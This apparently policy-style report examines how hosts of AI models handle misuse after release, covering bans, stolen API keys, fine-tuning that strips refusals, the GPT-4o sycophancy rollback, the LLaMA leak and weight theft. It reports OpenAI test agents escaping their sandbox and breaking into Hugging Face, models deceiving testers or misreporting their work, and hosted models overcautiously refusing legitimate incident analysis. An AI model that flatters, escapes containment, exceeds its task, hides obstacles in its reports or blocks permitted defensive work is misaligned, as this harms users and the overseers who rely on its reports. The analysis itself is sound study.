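A host can raise the cost of misuse by noticing it sooner or by making accounts harder to get, and the two effects multiply. Identity checks raise the price of an account. Anthropic says it can require them when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. The calculation leaves out the user's lost time, which may matter more than $4.

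Stolen API keys weaken identity checks, because the account belongs to a real customer who would pass one. They also complicate bans, because closing the account would punish the victim. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, which steals companies' data and demands payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports offers of resold keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a lone fraudster who used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini from September 2025 and had it rotate stolen keys.

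Trim also said that the product's instructions to Claude came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5, the hidden text that Anthropic places before each conversation. Maor calls this a significant escalation because he sees the prompt as the main way of telling Fable 5 what it must never do. That probably overstates the danger, because the product ran on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also relies on classifiers, which a leaked prompt doesn't switch off. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the cases it investigated up to August 2026.

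### Whether banned users return or switch models

Banned users sometimes come back. Besides the virology platform and the users OpenAI warned Anthropic about, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian propaganda operation that returned. The largest case involves distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool.

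Distillation can also copy a hosted model's abilities, without its safeguards, into weights that anyone can download. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable 5. Account bans had not driven Z.ai away, but Anthropic says the safeguards around the model made this so difficult that Z.ai's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

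There is less evidence about users moving to open-weight models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without it. The user's reports also mentioned that the wider propaganda effort used locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI banned the account only later, so this is an example of a refusal, rather than a ban, failing to stop an operation. The campaign reached very few people.

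In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write software for a state surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the customer's own machines with a local model, so Anthropic's ban ended the programming help but did not affect the system. The consultant had planned to use a local model before the ban, so the ban did not prompt that choice.

Some people keep using hosted models even when they have alternatives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that evaded OpenAI's regional block to write propaganda with ChatGPT instead of Chinese models. OpenAI doesn't know why they chose ChatGPT. The bird flu researcher also kept using weak versions of Claude.

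None of these reports gives the share of banned users who return or switch. A host would find it hard to measure, because it can count returning users only if it recognizes them and can't see people who run a downloaded model. The known cases therefore show that both happen, but not how often. A ban should matter most when the user needs something that only the best hosted models can do, which doesn't include writing short political posts.

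### Customers who want nothing stored

A host can review conversations later only if it stores them, but many companies don't want a supplier to keep theirs. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who may see their data. Hosts have offered such customers zero data retention. Live classifiers still check each request and answer, but the host then discards both, so it can't compare today's requests with last week's or search old conversations after it learns of a new jailbreak.

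Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the 30-day storage rule that came with Fable 5. From June 9, 2026, even customers with zero retention had to accept it to use the model. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If Anthropic noticed a slow misuse campaign on its 45th day, it would already have deleted any unflagged conversations from the first 15 days.

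Customers objected that the rule made the models hard to use with sensitive information, as Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports. In early September, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works:

1. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
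2. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities, or the use of stolen logins.
3. Any flag goes to the customer, whose own staff decide whether it is a real problem. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation.

The data still exists for a time, but Anthropic no longer holds it. Customers can choose the storage, the encryption keys and the fully automated review separately. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though cloud companies bill customers for the storage.

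EFS is well suited to stolen keys, because a company that is paying for someone else's attacks has a strong reason to act on a flag. It is less suited to customers that misuse the model themselves or profit from reselling access. The scientists on the virology platform used Claude through partners with zero retention, and under EFS a warning about them could have gone to those partners.

The customer's response time also becomes part of the exposure:

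exposure to a misuser = time to notice + time until the customer acts

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers will have to provide their own staff to handle alerts. Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for responding to alerts and doesn't say whether the automated systems can compare traffic between customers. They would need to do this to catch someone who spreads an attack across API keys stolen from several companies.

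Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases during fall 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary zero retention. For these customers, Anthropic suspended the monitoring over time that it had introduced in June, and relied on live classifiers and its selection of trustworthy customers. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system with a similar aim.

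### Fine-tuning a model without holding its weights

Bans and monitoring rely on the model staying as the host trained it, but in a fine-tuning service the host changes the weights at the customer's request. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. This weakened its safeguards enough that it answered harmful requests it would previously have refused.

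By 2024, removing the refusals from a downloaded model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5, according to Andy Arditi and colleagues. That price and OpenAI's fee are for different models and years, and the fee covered only the training. But both are so low that withholding the weights gives little protection if the host will train the model on whatever a customer sends.

A host can screen a customer's fine-tuning examples before training on them. Later researchers found that screening catches openly harmful data but isn't enough alone, because examples that look harmless one by one can still weaken a model's safeguards. A host can also limit how much training a customer may do, which gives defenses such as Booster a better chance of working than they have on downloaded weights.

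The host can test a tuned model before the customer gets access, because the model stays on the host's servers. If the model complies with 5 percent of harmful requests, a test with 50 requests has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and one with 100 has a 99 percent chance. The host should run the same test on the original model, which may also fail occasionally. A customer could also train a model to misbehave only in particular circumstances, and that model would pass unless the testers happened to recreate them.

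The second option is to filter the tuned model's answers. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, but it can't switch off a separate classifier on the host's server. The loss of refusals may not matter much for subjects that the classifiers cover, because refusal training contributed far less than the classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming. Hosts rely more on refusals for scams, propaganda and other subjects that their classifiers may not cover, and there a tuned model without refusals is much closer to a downloaded model that a user has altered. Probes that read a model's activations also need retesting, because fine-tuning can change those activations.

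If both measures fail, the host can switch off the tuned model and close the account, and nobody keeps a working copy. The customer still has the training examples and can submit them from another account or use them on a downloaded model. At 2023 prices, repeating the training would cost another $0.20, so getting a new account would be the larger obstacle. The host can make that harder by offering fine-tuning only to customers whose identity it has checked. It can also compare new training data with examples it has already rejected.

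## Rolling back GPT-4o and trying to recall LLaMA

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then rolled it back about five days later. Two years earlier, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked. Meta got some copies taken offline, but it could not take back the ones people had already downloaded.

### An update that flattered its users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The April update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

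OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on May 2, described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, several such signals score each answer, and their relative weights determine which behavior the training strengthens. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

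The table shows how this can happen, with invented scores for two answers to a user who proposes a bad business plan.

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Total if feedback counts for 20% | Total if feedback counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Both answers keep the same scores throughout, but the larger weight on feedback makes training favor praise.

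Before launch, OpenAI checked the update with automated tests, hands-on sessions with experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch covered mostly harm by malicious users, and no test measured sycophancy. The automated results were generally good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the trial users and later called that the wrong decision.

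The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because people tend to like flattery at first, which can lead them to prefer a sycophantic model in a short comparison.

### Five days from rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to roll out the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes its system prompt late that night |
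| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users have the old version back, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

The last row comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI fixed the problem by first rewriting the system prompt and then restoring the previous weights. The prompt change was quick because it didn't alter the weights, and it reduced much of the harm. Restoring the weights took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

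Most of the exposure came before OpenAI recognized the problem, as with the slow host in the hypothetical jailbreak example. But this fault was much easier to notice than a jailbreak, because users complained about it openly and OpenAI was already watching their feedback. The episode is good evidence that a host can restore an old version within days, but little evidence of how soon a host notices misuse.

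A rollback has an advantage over a new patch because the host already knows how the old version behaves with real users. But it also brings back the old version's flaws and removes whatever the update improved. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had been trying to make better use of memory and fresher data.

Of the four advantages of hosting, only the ability to revise the model made the rollback possible, but a revision had also caused the fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI changed the model for them without announcing it, because it expected the difference to be subtle. Someone running a downloaded model keeps the same version until they choose to replace it.

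The developer of an open-weight model could have handled a similar fault fairly well by publishing a corrected version, since most people who disliked the flattery would have installed it.

OpenAI changed its testing afterwards:

- Problems with behavior, such as deception or an unreliable personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is only a tester's judgment and the numbers look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
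- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

Nearly all of this happens before a full release, so developers of open-weight models could do it too, and they have more reason to.

### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for the weights, Meta decided case by case, and the license ruled out commercial use.

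A week later, on March 3, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. In a torrent, each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. Another person then proposed adding the link to LLaMA's official GitHub page, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. The four versions together took up about 235 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Giving weights to many people is risky even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If each recipient independently has the same small chance of leaking them, then

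chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − chance per recipient)^(number of recipients)

If each recipient had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the weights, a figure invented for illustration, sharing them with 10 people would give about a 5 percent chance of a leak, and sharing them with 1,000 would give more than 99 percent. The same reasoning applies to the proposal to give outside auditors full access to weights before a release. A few auditors working on the developer's own machines would add much less risk than a thousand researchers with their own copies.

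Meta sent takedown requests under copyright law, and GitHub removed a tool that downloaded the leaked files. By then, other people were building on LLaMA. On March 10, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Three days later, a Stanford team presented Alpaca, a version it had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. The team closed its public demo after about a week because of the cost and the model's false statements, but it left the training data and code online, and others used them to make their own versions.

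Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative, followed at the end of March. To respect Meta's license, its developers first published only the difference between their weights and the originals:

Vicuna's weights = LLaMA's weights + published difference

The difference is useless without the original model. An approved researcher could add the two together, but so could anyone with the leaked files.

The leak's long-term harm is hard to estimate. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a better model, under a license that allowed most commercial use. After that, an attacker had little reason to look for the leaked model.

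### Why a takedown leaves copies behind

A takedown request can remove files only from the computers of whoever receives it. If a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face agrees to the request, it deletes the page and its own copy of the file, but this doesn't affect copies that other people have downloaded. Weights are only numbers, so running them doesn't require a check with a server. A developer could distribute them with software that makes such a check, but users could load the same weights into other software.

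| Location of the copy | Effect of a takedown |
|---|---|
| A platform's page | Deletes the file and the listing, if the platform agrees |
| A website that only links to the file | Removes the link but not the file |
| A torrent | None, as long as someone who has the file keeps sharing it |
| A user's own drive | None |

A platform can also block new uploads of a file it has removed by computing a fingerprint, a short code derived from the file's contents. This catches exact copies, but compressing the model or training it a little more changes the fingerprint, so the platform would need another way to recognize the new file.

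Speed therefore matters a good deal:

copies left after a takedown = downloads before it + copies made from those downloads

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November a security project scanned all 3.27 million public model pages on Hugging Face and found five models that carried malware. The largest campaign had uploaded two of them just days before. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

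The people who downloaded those files were the intended victims, so a public warning can lead some of them to delete copies that a takedown can't remove. Someone who downloaded a model to attack others will ignore such a warning.

### One model removed, similar ones left up

Hugging Face's rules forbid models made to damage or break into systems. Stokel-Walker reported that it had taken down only one model marketed for cyberattacks, which was a version of GLM-5.3. Hugging Face removed it in early October 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

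Other models from the same account stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. A third version, from a different account, had supposedly passed tests in writing ransomware and software that records a victim's keystrokes. If these descriptions are accurate, removing one model did little to limit what people could download.

The advertising may have made the first model easier to act against. A platform can read a description in seconds, but it has to test a model to learn what the model can do. A rule based mainly on descriptions would be easy to get around, because the maker could upload the same weights again with a milder description.

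People disagree about whether platforms should take down more models whose safeguards have been removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing safeguards, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The security expert Alan Woodward accepts that professionals can use such models to investigate vulnerabilities, but sees clear risks in giving them away and wants Hugging Face to discuss its policy. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. Arditi, whose team had measured how cheaply people can remove refusals, wants researchers to look for ways to customize a model without removing all of its safeguards.

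Since the original weights of GLM-5.3 are public, even removing every altered version would not stop someone from making a new one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra was never released

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Some reports in September gave the impression that OpenAI had withdrawn a model from use, but GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers to cut off. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, was a different model.

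*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons for the cancellation. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it fell short in staying within the task it had permission to do and in telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that it was also more deceptive in tests. OpenAI said that instead of releasing the model, it would work on making its next ones safer.

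Holding a model back doesn't depend on hosting, because any developer can decide not to publish.

The decision also looks more like OpenAI's new testing policy than like the GPT-4o rollback. In 2025, the company tracked deception mainly to measure progress, and a poor result didn't directly block a launch. After the rollback, it promised to treat deception as a reason not to launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra.

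Later releases make it harder to judge how strict the standard is. In October, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, so it had not abandoned the whole series. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The fault may have been milder in the newer model, but OpenAI's summary doesn't compare the two.

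OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and adjusted what the model refuses. A newer version isn't always safer, so a host needs to keep the old version available until it has seen how the new one behaves.

### What withdrawing a hosted model can't undo

A rollback changes later answers, but people may already have acted on earlier ones. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked the updated GPT-4o for encouragement. The model celebrated hunger in its reply. For someone who really had the disorder, restoring the old version a few days later would not have undone the effect. Many people were also at risk. At an invented rate of one in 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users, answers like this would have seriously affected 5,000 people.

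A model's answers can also stay in use after the model is withdrawn. The Stanford team trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024, but the examples are still available for training other models. A host can make such copying harder, but it can't remove what another model has already learned. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI strengthened its protections against this copying for GPT-6.2 Astra.

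Many hosted models also run on other companies' clouds. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Amazon's AWS as a second place to get GPT-6 Astra. If a partner controls when its own service changes, the recall is complete only when the slowest one has finished:

time to withdraw everywhere = longest time taken by any service

If the developer takes one day to switch off a model and a partner takes four, an attacker with accounts at both keeps access for four days. Contracts can shorten the delay by letting the developer switch off the model on the partner's servers.

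Customers may object as well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested, some because they had become attached to it. The removal worked technically, but OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. A company that expects such a reaction may be slower to withdraw a model over a fault that its users don't mind or even enjoy. Businesses have a more practical objection, since a sudden withdrawal can stop their software from working, as the Fable 5 suspension did for many.

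### Stolen weights

All of these limits assume that the weights are still only on the servers of the host and its partners. If someone steals a copy, the host can't recall it. LLaMA is the best-known example of losing control this way, although nobody had to break into Meta's servers because Meta had already given the weights to outsiders.

A theft today could matter far more because models are now much more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

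The size of the files gives the host some time to respond. A thief who has to copy them over a network needs

time to copy = file size ÷ outgoing data rate

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6 Astra's size, but the open-weight GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 TB. Copying it at 100 megabits per second would take about 34 hours. If the host limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, it would take 140 days, or 35 if the thief first compressed the model to a quarter of its size. This is one reason to limit outgoing data, as OpenAI says it does. The limit doesn't help against an insider who carries the model out on a drive.

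If the host notices the theft in time, it can cut the connection, and a partial copy of a model is usually of little use. Once the thief has the whole file, a legal order to recall the model would work no better than Meta's takedown requests did. A government that stole the model might keep it secret and use it for its own operations, while a criminal might sell it or post it as a torrent.

After a model is stolen, withdrawing the hosted version could make matters worse. The thief would still have the model, but defenders would lose access to a tool they had been using to find and fix flaws in their own software.

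## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Defenders can lose a hosted model's help even while the model is running normally, if its safeguards misclassify them as attackers. This happened in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hosted models refused to do much of the analysis of the attack, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Supporters of open weights often cite the case.

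### How OpenAI's agents broke in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in its public products. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the break-in to a research model the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

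| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The agents reach the public internet |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online |
| 11 to 13 | The agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack and its use of GLM-5.2, without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
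| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved, and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models.

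The safeguards on hosted products were off during the break-in, so it is not evidence that they fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. OpenAI measured this itself, after the incident.

### What the hosted models refused

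According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team wanted AI agents to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, extract traces of the intruder, list the credentials it had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This meant sending large amounts of real attack code to hosted models, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending attack data or stolen credentials outside the company.

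The disclosure didn't name the models that refused. On July 27, Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* quotes that account as saying that "Claude Opus and Fable" refused a large part of the work, so those models may have done some of it. Telkom University's *AI safety regulations in the U.S. could give hackers an edge* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, presumes that OpenAI's models also refused, but notes that Hugging Face named only Anthropic.

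EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff had already contained the intrusion when GLM-5.2 helped to investigate it, although some headlines credited the model with fighting off the attack. If EconoTimes is right, the refusals delayed the investigation but didn't prolong the break-in.

### How supporters of open weights read the case

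Within days of the incident, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, called it a clear example of open models making cyber defense easier, and accused some AI safety advocates of stoking fears to win favorable regulation (*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged in the middle of an attack (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini, 2026). In its more restrained disclosure, the company said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

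David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. Applied consistently, this rule would leave all American models with no stronger safeguards than the least guarded Chinese model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests, so American models would have to accept them too.

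The incident shows that a host's safeguards can block legitimate work in an emergency, and that an open-weight model available at the time was good enough to do the work instead. It can't show how often this happens, or whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Ng later wrote in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused his own team's security requests. This fits other reports of Fable 5's false positives, but it is an anecdote from someone who already favored open models. Measuring the problem would require a count of legitimate security requests and the share that each host blocks.

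### A copy that nobody can withdraw

A host can tighten a safeguard overnight, and a customer may then find that the model no longer does a job it did the day before. The clearest example is Fable 5, which was suspended in June and returned in July with stricter safeguards.

The refusals at Hugging Face are a weaker example of this. Fable 5 had a wide safety margin from launch, and Claude Opus, which had not received the July patch, also refused. A host that had never changed its safeguards would probably have blocked the same requests. The trouble came more from a filter outside the model that the customer couldn't switch off than from the host's ability to revise it.

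A defender who downloads a model controls both the model and any filter around it. Hugging Face needed no permission to run GLM-5.2, which Willison notes has an MIT license, and had no Z.ai account that could be flagged. A security team can also test the model on old attack logs in June and rely on it to behave the same way in July. If someone disputes the team's findings a year later, the team can rerun the analysis on the same weights, whereas a host may have changed or retired its version by then.

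For a hosted model, an old test gradually becomes less reliable:

chance that a job still works = (1 − chance that one revision blocks it)^(number of revisions)

If a host revised its safeguards every month and each revision had a 3 percent chance of blocking a particular job, the job would have a 69 percent chance of still working after a year. The monthly schedule and the 3 percent figure are invented, and the calculation assumes that the host never corrects a mistake.

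A fixed copy also has disadvantages. It stays the same while attackers improve, and PromptArmor notes that concerns about hidden backdoors in foreign models persist. The defender also needs suitable hardware. Under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without a large GPU server could do the same. Another replied that four "sparks" would be enough, presumably meaning Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers. These have 128 GB of memory each, or 512 GB in total, and GLM-5.2 takes up about 377 GB when compressed to 4 bits per weight. The model would fit but run much more slowly than on a data-center machine.

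### The argument of The Open-Weight Paradox

Three months before the break-in, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), written by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued that restricting access to models can make them less safe. The argument starts from the fact that few countries can train advanced models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. Countries that can't train their own models can send data to a foreign provider or download a model that someone else has trained.

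If governments restrict those downloads without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial channels or to providers outside Western regulation. Almost nobody could then audit their activity, which is now partly auditable. As evidence that restrictions displace demand, the paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools.

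Gomes argues that training remains concentrated in a few countries, and that a country relying on a cheap foreign API still depends on the provider. Gomes is answering the objection that the gap between countries may close without help because computing is getting cheaper. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years.

There is some evidence for displacement, but it is indirect. The smuggling case is about chips, and the survey is about employees disobeying their employers, often by using hosted tools whose providers can still monitor them. Neither shows what happens when a developer withholds weights. A closer parallel is the virology platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions through a channel that was harder to monitor.

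Some displacement is also not enough to make a restriction backfire. As a rough test,

harm after the restriction ÷ harm before = share of misusers who switch × harm each then does, relative to before

Suppose that 30 percent of misusers switch to an alternative, where each does twice as much harm because nobody is watching, and the rest stop. Total harm would still fall by 40 percent (0.3 × 2 = 0.6). The restriction would backfire only if each person who switched did more than 3.3 times as much harm as before. These numbers are invented, and real ones can't be derived from the smuggling and survey figures.

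The loss of oversight also depends on what people were using before. Developers already can't see what someone does with downloaded weights on a private machine, so a switch to another downloaded model changes little. More oversight is lost when restrictions drive users away from hosted models, because the provider could see their requests until they left. At Hugging Face, the work moved to private servers after the hosted models refused, and no AI company could observe it there, though in this case that was an advantage.

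In 2023, people could fine-tune safeguards away on OpenAI's hosted models as well as on downloaded ones. This supports another premise, that restricting weights misses the main weakness, but a host has countermeasures that the developer of a downloaded model lacks.

Gomes doesn't want unrestricted release, and concedes that the same weights that give countries independence also let people remove safeguards. The paper proposes building checks into chips that could record training runs or limit unapproved work. These checks might make open weights safer, but they could also mean that users again need the kind of permission Delangue was glad to avoid. Older chips without the checks would remain in use.

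### Vetted access in an emergency

Because an attacker can also claim to be investigating an attack, hosts have set up programs that check who the user is. OpenAI's is called Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has a verification program for security professionals. Approved users get models with fewer restrictions on security work.

Hugging Face's experience provides some evidence of how quickly OpenAI admits companies to its program. On July 21, at least five days after Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had brought the company into the program. Hugging Face was an unusual applicant, because OpenAI's own models had attacked it and the two companies were already investigating together. An unknown company applying during an attack might wait longer, but this case doesn't show how long.

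The agents went from one server to administrator-level access in under 13 hours, so a vetted-access program that took a full day to approve an applicant would be too late for the most urgent work. Vetted access therefore mainly helps organizations that register before they need it. It leaves out those that never expected an attack, and probably many small ones with no security staff to apply.

Approval may not remove every obstacle. PromptArmor wrote in July that Anthropic's program covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, and that security teams still reported blocks on models with relaxed safeguards. Fable 5's 30-day storage rule was also a problem for material that contains passwords and customer data. Eligible customers no longer have to accept the rule, but they still send that material to a hosted model.

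Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for security executives, writes on the website of the training company SANS that an exception process is not a fallback. He recommends testing an open-weight model with hacking skills before an attack happens, so that it can serve as one. Hugging Face gives the same advice.

An opinion article in Transformer suggests a compromise in which developers of the most advanced models would give the weights only to verified users for approved purposes. A defender could then keep a copy that no host could switch off. But any recipient could leak the weights, as someone did with LLaMA.

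### Attackers can download it too

Criminals can use GLM-5.2 for the same tasks as security teams. Less than two weeks after its launch, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Those who don't want to jailbreak it themselves can look for a copy without safeguards. Hugging Face itself hosts thousands of such copies of various models.

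The defenders had the easier task in this case, because reading a log of an attack takes less skill than finding new vulnerabilities and combining them into an attack. GLM-5.2 completed none of the long attacks in Irregular's tests, yet it could help explain an attack of that kind afterwards. An open-weight model may therefore be useful to defenders before it is good enough for the most ambitious attackers.

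That period may be short. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai planned to release about six weeks after the break-in, did better in Irregular's tests. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to soon be about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI could at least take its own model out of use, which no developer could have done if an attacker had used a downloaded model. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models and locking away the weights, but on July 29 it found and stopped another version that was still running.

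### Correcting a wrongful refusal

A host can loosen a filter as well as tighten it, and Hugging Face sent its feedback to the providers concerned. The delay works much like the exposure to a jailbreak:

duration of a wrongful refusal = time to report + time to correct

The first part should be short, because a blocked customer has a strong reason to report the block, unlike someone who finds a jailbreak. Correcting the filter can take much longer. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's overly broad biology classifier 59 days after launch.

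A correction on that scale would help the next company to investigate an attack, but Hugging Face needed an answer the same day. A host could respond faster by lifting the restriction for one verified customer, which requires no retraining. To do that during an attack, it would need on-call staff who can confirm within an hour or two that the person asking works for the victim.

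## Legal duties after release in the EU and US states

The hosts described so far patched, restricted or withdrew their models by choice, except in response to the US export order of June 2026. The EU now requires developers of the most capable models to keep managing the risks after release, and several US states have passed laws with narrower duties. A developer that can still change its model can fulfill most of these duties more easily.

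### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and placed it on the EU market. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the current text, a model presumptively belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates that number:

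training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data

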